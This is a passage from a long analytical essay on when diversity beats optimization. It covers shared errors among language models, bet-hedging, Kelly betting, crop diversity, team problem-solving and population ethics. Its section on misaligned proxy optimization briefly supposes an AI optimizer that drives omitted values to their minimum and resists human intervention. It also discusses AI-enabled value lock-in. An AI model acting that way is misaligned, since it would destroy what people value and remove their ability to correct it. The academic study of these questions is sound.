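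Total welfare also leaves out what happens to individual applicants. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If they all used the same language model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none. Some of these were probably poor candidates whom any competent evaluator would reject, so the 20% figure overstates the harm from shared mistakes.

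### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues also found that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If three wrong answers attract 70%, 20% and 10% of mistakes, two unrelated models that both err will agree 54% of the time. Faulty answer keys also inflate the figure, since two models that give the true answer then count as making the same mistake. This may partly explain why more accurate models agreed more often when they were "wrong", even if they came from different companies. But on the larger leaderboard, having the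 same developer also raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6.

Shared mistakes limit what people can gain by consulting several models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The variance formula for the fields implies that averaging three equally good forecasters with that correlation cuts the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. The paper contrasts 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but that range comes from other research. Forecasters' errors on yes-or-no questions are correlated partly because everyone faces the same surprises, so even two people who independently answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors.

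Voting has also been disappointing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting gave no way to tell which one. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting helped less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent, and no combination beat the best model. Combinations of different models did better than repeated attempts by the same one.

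*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the correlations between pairs of models' failures don't determine how often all the models fail at once. For example, three models might each be wrong half the time. In one case, either none of them fails or exactly two do, with the four possible patterns equally likely. In another, either exactly one fails or all three do, again with the four patterns equally likely. Every pair has a correlation of zero in both cases, but all three models fail together a quarter of the time in the second case and never in the first.

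All 67 models in Chen's test missed the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%), so no method that picks one of the models' answers can score above 94.8% on that set. A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted that they would all miss about 2.1%. The 5.2% estimate rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key or the automatic grading would make every model appear to fail together. Even so, it is sound practical advice to add models that fail on different questions rather than simply more models.

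### Why different models give similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* found that the average similarity between different models' answers to open-ended questions ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American company, shared whole phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case. But the lower end of the similarity range is weak evidence of convergence, because Schaeffer and colleagues measured typical scores of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with different ideas. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) reports scores of 0.78 to 0.88 between model families that wrote about proverbs. These scores are also hard to interpret, because texts about the same proverb should resemble each other.

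Counting ideas gives clearer evidence. *Artificial Hivemind* described 25 models' metaphors about time as two groups, one comparing it to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled answers from 43 of the original project's models, 90.2% used a river, and the rest were spread across many rarer ideas, including weaving at 3.3%. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested on their own set of models. The river is also an ancient human metaphor, so people might often choose it too.

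Models can become very similar when each narrows to its most likely answer and that answer is the same for all of them. Suppose people give three answers to a question in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Two models that reproduce those shares exactly will match 38% of the time, as often as two people would, and neither has lost any variety. If each model narrows to a single answer, they will match every time if it is the same answer and never if it isn't.

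Shared training data is a plausible source of common favourites. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) looked for them in base models. When a prompt imitated the opening of a chatbot's reply, 87% of one model's metaphors for time used a river, and 85% and 76% of two other models' used a thief. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned one of the models on about 1,000 examples, including a single metaphor for each of five topics. If the model already favoured a metaphor, it then used that metaphor in 48% to 92% of its answers. If it was given an odd food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, it didn't start using it. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but can't introduce one. That conclusion is too strong, because five to seven copies of the odd metaphor for time were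 enough to teach it, and commercial training sets are far larger than theirs.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning causes the narrowing. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from a base model and ten from its fine-tuned version. The base model's answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, and the fine-tuned model's into 3.6. The groups depended on shared wording, so part of the difference may be in style.

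These findings are compatible if the original training data makes a few answers likely and fine-tuning then concentrates the model on one of them. The preferred answer can change during training, as Fortier and colleagues saw when they compared versions of the same model. Models could therefore also become alike because their developers fine-tune them on similar examples, or on text written by one another's models. Optimization for reward seems to contribute less. In the models that Fortier and colleagues tested at each stage, answers were already very similar before any training on preferences or rewards, which made them only modestly more similar.

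Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shared data most directly in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of small image and text models and varied how much training data each pair shared. More overlap generally made the models' internal representations more alike. So did training them on more similar tasks, and the effect was strongest when both increased. The experiment supports shared data as one cause of similarity, but it measured small models' representations rather than chatbots' answers, so it doesn't show how much of the similarity between today's chatbots comes from shared data.

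## When variety pays in the long run

In an ordinary year, the best single variant usually beats a mixture. The case for variety therefore depends on how results build up over many years and on whether people can get a discarded variant back when they need it.

### When the best average shrinks

Suppose that six years in ten are wet and the rest are dry. A plant of type A leaves 2 descendants in a wet year and an average of 0.25 in a dry one, and type B does the reverse. The average yearly growth factor is 1.3 for A and 0.95 for B, so selecting for the best average keeps only A.

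But yearly growth factors multiply, so one dry year cancels two wet ones. In a typical decade, with six wet years and four dry ones, a population of A multiplies by $2^6 \times 0.25^4 = 0.25$. Its long-run yearly growth factor is the geometric mean of the yearly factors, $2^{0.6} \times 0.25^{0.4} = 0.87$, so it shrinks by about 13% a year.

The average of 1.3 is still correct. Over ten years A multiplies by $1.3^{10} = 13.8$ on average, but 45% of that figure comes from the 0.6% chance that all ten years are wet and the population grows 1,024-fold. The chance that A is larger than at the start is 38% after ten years and 9% after a hundred.

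Now consider a lineage in which every plant, whatever its own type, produces a share $a$ of A seeds and $1-a$ of B seeds.

| Share of A seeds | Wet year | Dry year | Average | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.30 | −13% |
| 80% | 1.65 | 0.60 | 1.23 | +10% |
| 63% | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.17 | +15% |
| 50% | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 | +12.5% |
| 0% | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.95 | −43% |

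The best share is about 63%. The lineage has to renew the mixture each year, because separate lines of pure A and pure B growing side by side would both die out. In the mixed lineage, each year's survivors replenish both types.

Biologists call this bet-hedging. The seeds of many desert plants don't all sprout after the first good rain, so a later drought can't kill them all. In 2007 the ecologist Lawrence Venable reported that, among ten such species in Arizona, the species with less predictable reproduction had more seeds stay dormant. Similarly, in some bacteria, a few cells in a genetically uniform colony stop growing. This reduces their offspring in good times but lets them survive antibiotics.

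In the example, selection would replace pure A with the mixed lineage. One kind of lineage would take over, as the strong claim predicts, but it would keep producing two kinds of plant.

### Kelly's rule and where it fails

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes the same problem for a gambler who gets tips over an unreliable wire and can bet at even odds. If the tips are right 60% of the time, betting everything raises the gambler's average wealth by 20% per bet, more than any other stake would. But it also leaves only a 0.6% chance of having any money after ten bets.

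If the gambler bets a fraction $\ell$ each time and wins with probability $q$, the long-run growth rate is

$$q\ln(1+\ell) + (1-q)\ln(1-\ell),$$

which is highest at $\ell = 2q - 1$. With $q = 0.6$, the gambler should bet 20% and will grow richer by about 2% per bet. When there are several possible outcomes and the odds are fair, Kelly shows that the gambler should divide the money among them in proportion to their probabilities. The plant lineage would likewise do best with 60% A and 40% B if the wrong type left no seeds at all. It can lean slightly further towards A because the wrong type leaves a few.

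The rule assumes that winnings are reinvested. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. His gains add up instead of multiplying, so he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return. The rule also isn't compelling for a single choice. If betting stops after a fixed number of rounds, the best strategy depends on how much the gambler minds going broke.

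Stable conditions also remove the need to hedge. With the growth factors above, pure A is best when more than eight in nine years are wet. It is also best if its output falls by no more than a third in a dry year. Hedging helps only if bad years hit all the plants together. If each plant's seeds scatter over many fields with separate weather, good and bad fields average out within each year, and pure A grows by nearly 30% a year.

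### Weitzman's crops

What farmers plant may affect the chance of a new crop disease, unlike the chance of rain. Weitzman (2000), in *Economic Profitability versus Ecological Entropy*, built a model in which a crop attracts more pathogens as it covers more land. The crop consists of $B$ equal stands, and each pathogen has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying any given stand. With $S$ independent pathogens, a stand dies with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^S$.

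To link $S$ to area, Weitzman borrows a rule from ecology, that larger islands hold more species, and sets $S = kB^z$. On islands, $z$ is typically between 0.24 and 0.34. The chance that the whole crop dies out is then

$$P(B) = \left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^{kB^z}\right]^B.$$

The table uses values picked for illustration: $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $k = 1$ and $z = 0.3$.

| Stands | Pathogens | Chance that a given stand survives | Chance that the whole crop dies out |
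|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 2 | 81% | 0.000006% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 43% | practically zero |
| 1 million | 63 | 0.13% | practically zero |
| 10 million | 126 | 0.0002% | 0.000003% |
| 20 million | 155 | 0.000008% | 20% |
| 100 million | 251 | practically zero | 99.97% |

A tiny crop is in danger because a few deaths can wipe it out, and a huge one because it has so many pathogens. As a crop grows, the change from near safety to near-certain extinction is abrupt, but heavy losses come first. At a million stands, extinction is still practically impossible, although farmers would already be losing almost the entire harvest. Weitzman expects any real effect to appear as a gradual rise in spending on crop protection, not as a sudden loss of the food supply.

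With several crops, the chance that all of them die out is the product of the separate chances. For small $\varepsilon$, a stand of crop $i$ dies with probability of about $\varepsilon k B_i^z$. If crop $i$ has a share $q_i$ of a fixed total $B$, the logarithm of the product is

$$\text{constant} + zB\sum_i q_i \ln q_i = \text{constant} - zBH.$$

Total failure is therefore least likely when the entropy $H$ of the crop shares is highest. To balance this safety against income, society should choose the shares that maximize $\sum_i t_i q_i + \lambda H$, where $t_i$ is the profit from growing a little more of crop $i$ and $\lambda$ is the value placed on safety. The solution is

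$$q_i = \frac{e^{t_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{t_j/\lambda}}.$$

This is also the formula for the best policy in reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$. Suppose three crops have profits of 10, 9 and −2. With $\lambda = 4$, their best shares of the land are 55%, 43% and 3%. With $\lambda = 1$, they are 73%, 27% and less than 0.001%. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the most profitable crop's share approaches 100%.

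Even the crop that loses money gets some land, because the first few stands of a rare crop attract few diseases and add a lot of safety. Farmers wouldn't choose these shares on their own, since most of the risk from an extra field falls on others. Weitzman shows that the right taxes equal the values of $t_i$, which here means taxes of 10 on the first crop and 9 on the second, and a subsidy of 2 for the third.

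The link with entropy rests on strong assumptions. The approximation for small $\varepsilon$ doesn't hold in the lower rows of the table, where almost every stand dies. Weitzman calls applying the island rule to world agriculture a "leap of faith", and does not settle the value of $\lambda$. The model also treats deaths as independent, although real diseases spread between neighbouring fields and related crops. Before the corn blight of 1970, American hybrids would have scored well on entropy despite their shared cytoplasm.

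### The value of keeping an option

Weitzman notes that storing viable seed can serve the same purpose as planting an acre. This is true only if people can switch crops after the trouble starts. The desert plant can't switch, because it has to produce its seeds before the weather is known. People who can switch later don't need to keep using the worse variant as long as they can bring it back. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open option value.

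Suppose a seed bank pays $c$ a year to store an old wheat variety. Each year there is a probability $h$ that a new disease makes the variety necessary, and having it then saves $R$, the cost of recreating it plus the harvests lost in the meantime. With an interest rate of $r$ and all sums falling at the end of the year, the value of keeping the variety is

$$\frac{hR - c}{r + h}.$$

The variety is worth keeping if $hR$ is greater than $c$. Suppose $h$ is 1%, $r$ is 3% and recreating the variety would cost $5 million.

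| How the variety is kept | Yearly cost | Saving if needed | Net value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a freezer | $20,000 | $5 million | +$750,000 |
| In a freezer, but easy to recreate | $20,000 | $1 million | −$250,000 |
| In farmers' fields, at a lower yield | $200,000 | $5 million | −$3,750,000 |

Seed from a freezer takes time to multiply, though. If each kilogram of wheat sown yields 30 kilograms, and a hectare needs 100 kilograms of seed, one stored kilogram takes six seasons to supply a million hectares. If growers couldn't wait that long, some of the variety may have to stay in the fields. Stored variants also miss later improvements, so semen from a 1960 bull carries none of the gains breeders have made since.

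The probability $h$ must be the chance that growers need this variety and that nothing else in the collection would meet that need. A second variety with the same resistance adds almost nothing, so a small collection of very different varieties can be worth more than a large one of similar varieties. Similarly, the damaged robot recovered because its map held gaits that used the legs in different ways. Nobody knows $h$ precisely, but where storage is very cheap, even a rough guess can be enough to decide whether to keep a variety.

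### Do diverse groups beat the best individuals?

Variety can also help people working together on one problem. In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that this benefit comes from combining tools, because one person can improve an answer that another person couldn't. It doesn't come from spreading risk, as in a portfolio of investments.

Hong and Page (2004) make the best-known argument for this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They treat a problem solver as a rule that turns any starting answer into one that is at least as good. A group passes an answer around until nobody can improve it. They assume that no solver always finds the best answer, that some solver can improve any answer short of the best, and that a single solver has the highest average score. They prove that, with large enough numbers of solvers, a group drawn at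 random does better than a group of the top scorers.

In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) gives an example with four possible answers and three solvers. The table shows the value each solver reaches from each starting value.

| Starting value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
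| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach 1, because each can continue where the other gets stuck. In the theorem, the same solver can be drawn many times. Twenty random draws include both solver 1 and solver 2 in 99.9% of cases, so the random group almost always scores 1. But if we make 1,000 draws and keep the best twenty, we will almost certainly get twenty copies of solver 1, which score 0.75, the same as one copy.

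In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that Hong and Page's theorem is trivial. A group that includes everyone will naturally beat many copies of one member, and an employer can't clone job applicants. She also found that the theorem fails if two answers can have the same value, though an extra assumption fixes this error. Hong and Page had acknowledged that the identical copies come from their simplified version, and they say that the top solvers in a more general version are only similar. Even so, the theorem gives no guidance about a real team of ten.

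Their simulation is better evidence. They arranged 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value from 0 to 100. Each solver had a list of three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved ahead by one of those lengths whenever this led to a higher value. They compared the ten solvers with the best individual scores to ten chosen at random.

| Group size and longest step | Top scorers | Random group |
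|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The top scorers tended to use the same few step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. Thompson also found that random groups beat groups of top scorers, but she attributed this to randomness, which often helps algorithms. The groups she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the typical random group.

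Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reply convincingly in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Hong and Page's diversity measure compares step lengths position by position, so it treats the lists 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues built groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these beat the random groups. The random groups had done well because they usually contained more kinds of step. Grim and colleagues also repeated the original comparison 1,000 times, and the random group won 97.6% of the time.

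But they found that "ability" in this simulation is mostly luck. Because the values are random, a solver that does well on one circle is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. They therefore smoothed the circles by spacing out the random values and joining them with straight lines, so that neighbouring points had similar values. Good solvers then tended to stay good on new circles. Once the random values were more than about four points apart on average, groups of top scorers beat random groups, though by only 0.760 to 0.756 in one typical comparison. Random groups regained the lead when solvers had a much wider choice of steps. Making the groups smaller helped the top scorers.

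*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, concludes that these models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability. Romaniega proves that ability beats diversity under assumptions that exclude clones. The original theorem therefore doesn't prove that random hiring works or that experts are overrated. The simulation also provides no direct evidence about race or gender. Hong and Page studied differences in how people solve problems, and they warn that groups whose members have different backgrounds can have more conflict and less trust.

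The ten best individuals don't necessarily make the best team of ten. A manager who scores people one at a time can't see that two of them would get stuck in the same place. A manager who scores whole teams still has a single objective, but would often pick people who differ, because a second copy of the best person adds nothing. Whether strong selection removes variety here therefore depends on whether the manager scores individuals or teams.

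### Temporary disagreement

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled how research communities decide which ideas to keep working on. Each scientist in the model uses whichever of two methods looks better so far, then updates after seeing some colleagues' results. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the community sometimes abandoned the better method after a run of bad luck, and nobody then collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

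Suppose an old method works 50% of the time and a new one works 60% of the time. A laboratory tries the new method ten times and drops it if it works fewer than five times, which happens in 17% of cases. If five laboratories all follow the first one's result, there is a 17% chance that all five drop the new method. If each runs its own ten trials before hearing from the others, the chance that all five drop it is about 0.01%.

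Zollman's example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in samples from more than 1,000 stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

Disagreement can also keep a worse method in use. If the new method works only 40% of the time, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the five separate laboratories will keep using it after ten trials. In Zollman's model, limited communication and stubborn scientists each helped, but together they could keep a community divided indefinitely, so the disagreement has to be temporary. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) later found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, for instance because the two methods are nearly equal and each scientist has little data.

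*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to other models of group search, including Hong and Page's. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found that simulated groups did best when people with different abilities worked side by side. Long-run results were also best when people with similar knowledge were clustered together, because this kept the clusters different from one another.

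### When to narrow

A community can safely agree once the evidence is strong enough. In the laboratory example, the better method looks worse than the old one 17% of the time after ten trials, but only 1.7% of the time after a hundred. Keeping five laboratories on separate paths beyond that point adds little protection.

Narrowing is also right when each use is independent of the others and the gains add up. Someone who asks a language model a thousand unrelated maths questions and takes the first answer to each should want the highest pass@1.

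The value of diversity also depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that in earlier research, diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups estimated a quantity, but less when they faced hard technical problems. If the team is small and skill carries over from one problem to the next, a manager can reasonably hire the highest-scoring candidates.

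How strongly to select can also depend on the time available. A breeder who will retire in twenty years has little reason to select as gently as Robertson's limit suggests, but successors may wish selection had been gentler, which is a reason to freeze some semen from the rejected bulls. Similarly, a developer can release a narrow language model and keep the broader version it came from, since storage costs almost nothing.

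## What a loss of diversity would mean for the value of the long-term future

Growers can bring back an old wheat variety because someone elsewhere kept the seed and still wants it. If a whole civilization pursued one objective for as long as it lasted, there might be nobody left outside it to notice a mistake. Philosophers and AI researchers give two easily confused reasons for thinking such a future would be worse.

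Diversity may have instrumental value because it protects people who have chosen the wrong objective. That reason no longer applies if the objective is right. Diversity may also have final value, meaning that a world with many kinds of good life is better than a world with one kind, even if nobody has made a mistake.

### An objective that leaves something out

A theorem supports the instrumental reason. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that people want more of and that compete for limited resources. An optimizer receives a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and increases it as far as possible.

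If the process settles down, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, so the process would not yet have settled.

How much people lose depends on the trade-off between the attributes they value. Suppose the only attributes are comfort $x$ and variety $y$, utility is $x + y$, and resources limit the world to $2^x + 2^y \le 16$. The proxy includes only comfort.

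| Comfort | Highest possible variety | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6.0 |
| 3.5 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| 3.9 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 3.99 | −3.2 | 0.8 |
| 3.999 | −6.5 | −2.5 |

Comfort can never reach 4, but variety can fall as far as its minimum allows. If the minimum is −10, utility ends near −6. If it is 0, utility ends at 3.9, which is a loss but not a disaster. With a different limit, $x + y \le 6$, variety still falls to its minimum, but comfort can rise by one unit for each unit of variety lost, so utility stays at 6 if the optimizer wastes nothing.

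A second theorem gives the general condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible worlds that reach it is compact, which here means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. The straight-line limit does not meet this condition, because comfort can rise forever while utility stays at 6.

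The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best outcome gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing only the first two raises each to 7.1 and cuts content diversity and community well-being to zero, for a total of 14.1, only 29% below the maximum. A population can't have fewer than one type, so the theorem predicts disaster from lost diversity only if a world with one type is itself disastrous, and no theorem about optimization can settle whether it is.

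The proof also assumes that the attributes compete and that the proxy stays fixed. Omitting an attribute is less dangerous if the proxy depends on it indirectly, as milk yield depends on a cow being fertile enough to calve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss disappears if the optimizer holds every omitted attribute at its current level, although that is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list. People can also change the proxy. If comfort starts at 1 and variety at 3.8, optimizing a proxy that counts only comfort improves the world until comfort reaches 3, and then someone should replace the proxy. This works if the optimizer wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from intervening.

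### The missing value of boredom

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that a future could lose almost all its value by leaving out a single element of human values. In his main example, a mind shares nearly all human values but doesn't get bored by repetition, so it might replay "a single highly optimized experience" until the end of time. Another mind might enjoy the feeling of discovery without discovering anything, and a third might make real discoveries with no consciousness to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

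Variety can be useful to a mind without lasting. Even if any intelligent mind needs something like boredom to avoid getting stuck, Yudkowsky argues that most minds would explore only as much as is efficient and then exploit the best option they had found. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a mind will have a million experiences, and each new kind has a random value between 0 and 1. If it samples some kinds and then repeats the best one, it does best by sampling about 1,400, which means it spends more than 99.8% of its existence on repeats.

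In 2019, the AI researcher Katja Grace doubted that any small error in describing human values would lose everything. She pointed out that programs trained on photographs produce convincing faces although nobody can write down exactly what a face is. Yudkowsky's examples also delete one value completely and keep the others, which isn't a small error in the ordinary sense. A mind that got bored half as easily as people do would still look for new experiences. Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on how hard the mind optimizes and whether anyone can correct it, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

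Others object that it is parochial to call a future worthless because its inhabitants don't share human values. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome a civilization too strange for him to understand. But the wish for a strange and varied future is itself a human value, and he sees no reason for a mind without that wish to produce one. This is a good answer to someone who expects variety to appear by itself, but it doesn't show that repetition is bad, which is an assumption behind the boredom example.

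### Whether copies of the best life are enough

Many utilitarians hold the total view, on which the value of a world is the sum of its inhabitants' welfare. On this view, endlessly copying the best experience loses no value. Some utilitarians call the ideal material "hedonium", Carl Shulman's word for whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure from given resources.

*The Saturation View* (2026) derives this conclusion without assuming the total view. The Forethought draft, which the philosopher William MacAskill wrote from joint work with Christian Tarsney, uses two principles that most theories of population ethics accept. If three different lives have welfare of 10, 9 and 8, raising the second and third to 10 makes the world better, because two people gain and nobody loses (Pareto). Replacing those two lives with copies of the first then leaves the world equally good, because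 welfare is still 10, 10 and 10 (Anonymity). Three copies of the best life are therefore better than the three original lives.

MacAskill rejects this result. He asks whether you would choose to relive your best moment forever, even if you were guaranteed never to feel bored. He thinks most people would prefer a range of wonderful experiences, and if variety matters within a life, it may matter across lives. He also compares lives to works of art, since the thousandth replica of Michelangelo's *David* adds less than the original did. A sceptic could reply that we have these intuitions because variety is useful, or because we are uncertain about what is good. MacAskill grants that both play a part but still finds the uniform world worse when he sets them aside. Readers who don't share that reaction have much less reason to agree with him, as MacAskill (2026) admits in his replies to comments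 on *The Saturation View*.

Under his alternative, each life adds less value when many similar lives exist. For illustration, let the value of all lives of one type be $1000w/(w + 1000)$, where $w$ is their total welfare. The table compares copies of the best life with a mix of the three original lives in equal numbers, assuming the three are too different to count as similar.

| Lives | Total welfare: copies | Total welfare: varied | Saturation value: copies | Saturation value: varied |
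|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 27 | 29 | 27 |
| 300 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 750 | 1,418 |
| 3 million | 30 million | 27 million | 1,000 | 3,000 |

In a small population, copies are better on both views. In a huge one, variety is worth three times as much as copies on the saturation view, even though it reduces welfare by 10%. The formula works like fitness sharing in a genetic algorithm, where a candidate gets a lower score if the population already has many like it.

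The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the uniform world to the varied one makes some people worse off and nobody better off. *The Reified Referent* likewise denies that a change can improve the world if no individual gains from it. MacAskill replies that a rich life similarly contains moments that are less than the best available, and that the objection would also rule out any value in art or nature beyond its benefit to someone. Many utilitarians already accept that implication.

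MacAskill considers suffering the strongest argument against his view. If repeated bad things also count for less, then in the illustration, the torture of a new victim with welfare of −10 counts about 100 million times less than the first victim's once a million similar victims exist, yet it is no less terrible for the new victim. He could exempt suffering from the discount, but then there would be no limit to how bad an outcome could be, while there would still be a limit to how good one could be. Preventing a tiny chance of vast suffering could then outweigh everything else.

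Someone also has to decide which lives are alike. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticizes the attempt to draw a fixed map of valuable experiences and connects it to the kind of planning that the philosopher Karl Popper attacked. MacAskill does choose the map's structure partly to give the moral conclusions he finds plausible. Users of MAP-Elites face the same difficulty when they choose a grid.

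A commenter on MacAskill's replies suggested that the problem may lie in the theory of welfare. If a good life includes relationships with people unlike oneself, a world of clones doesn't contain the best lives. This view would justify preserving some variety without valuing it for its own sake. It would still allow a whole varied community to be copied over and over, which the commenter found much less troubling than a world of clones.

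### Values without a common scale

Isaiah Berlin argued in the 1950s that liberty, equality and other ultimate values conflict, and that no single measure can rank every compromise between them. Joseph Raz later developed a test for whether two options are incommensurable. Suppose a career in music is neither better nor worse than one in law. If the two were equally good, a slightly better musical career would be better than the legal one. If it isn't, the original two careers are incommensurable.

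If values are incommensurable, no single number we could optimize would capture how good the future is. But incommensurability alone doesn't make a diverse world better. If a career in music is neither better nor worse than another career, a world with only musicians needn't be worse than a world with both careers. The argument for diversity also needs the premise that people have a reason to realize each value somewhere.

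The main objection is that people choose between such values all the time. A government that pays for both hospitals and orchestras puts an implicit price on each. Pluralists can answer that choosing an option doesn't prove it was better. That seems right, but it leaves them with little advice about how much of each value a future should contain. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) sets these theories aside by assuming that any two futures can be compared, which he acknowledges is a substantial assumption.

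### How narrow the target may be

*Better Futures* is a series of essays, two of them co-written by Fin Moorhouse, about futures in which humanity survives. The series measures a future's value by comparing it with gambles. For example, a future is half as good as the best feasible one if it is as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a free, peaceful and abundant society could achieve far less than half the value of the best achievable future, for instance by mistreating digital minds or filling space with identical lives when diversity matters. In their simplest model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48. One low factor is enough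 to make the product low. Four factors at 0.95 and one at 0.05 give a product of only 0.04, though their average is 0.77.

How much value a loss of diversity would destroy depends mostly on the assumption that diversity multiplies the future's value. If a total lack of diversity halved that value instead of reducing it to zero, a mistake about diversity alone couldn't remove more than half. Measuring futures as fractions of the possible value can also make good ones sound bleak. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, he warned that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the possible value needn't be barren or hollow, since our own world with all the pain removed might score that low.

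The essays also show why no future is good on every view. If value adds up across regions of space, then in the best future, the use of resources that gives the most value per unit is repeated everywhere. On the saturation view, that future achieves very little of the possible value. MacAskill argues that even a wide variety of human-like lives might achieve only a small fraction of it, because alien and artificial kinds of life would be missing. He offers this as a partial answer to Grace, but the answer helps only if the saturation view is roughly right.

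### Lock-in and moral uncertainty

Lock-in means that one set of values gains lasting control of the future. It differs from uniformity, since a society in which everyone agrees can still change its mind, and a constitution could permanently protect many ways of life. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued that advanced AI could let whoever controls it entrench their values indefinitely, and that people should keep many moral views alive until they understand ethics much better. His argument has strong historical support, because most societies accepted slavery or the subjugation of women for thousands of years, and a lock-in at almost any earlier date would have preserved both.

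*Better Futures* suggests a possible deadline, because the first wave of space settlement could determine who controls nearly all the resources that will ever be available. MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a society with little risk of catastrophe, where many moral outlooks can flourish and people can still choose among many futures after careful reflection.

Moral uncertainty doesn't always favour a mixture, however. Suppose we give 60% credence to one theory and 40% to another, and resources spent on one have no value if the other is right. If value is proportional to resources, giving everything to the first theory has an expected value of 0.60, and a 60–40 split has only 0.52. The split removes the 40% chance of getting nothing, but it lowers the average. If value instead grows as the square root of resources, the best split gives the first theory 69% and has an expected value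 of 0.72, against 0.60 for giving it everything. If people could wait and find out which theory was right, they could give it everything and get a value of 1.

The case for delay is therefore stronger than the case for a permanent mixture. The reasoning is the same as for keeping an old variety in a seed bank, but it assumes that people will recognize the right answer and act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt this in *Convergence and Compromise*. If there are objective moral truths, they may be too alien to motivate anyone, and if there aren't, people with different starting points may never converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more plausible that some people will come to hold good values and will trade with the rest.

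### From crops and algorithms to civilizations

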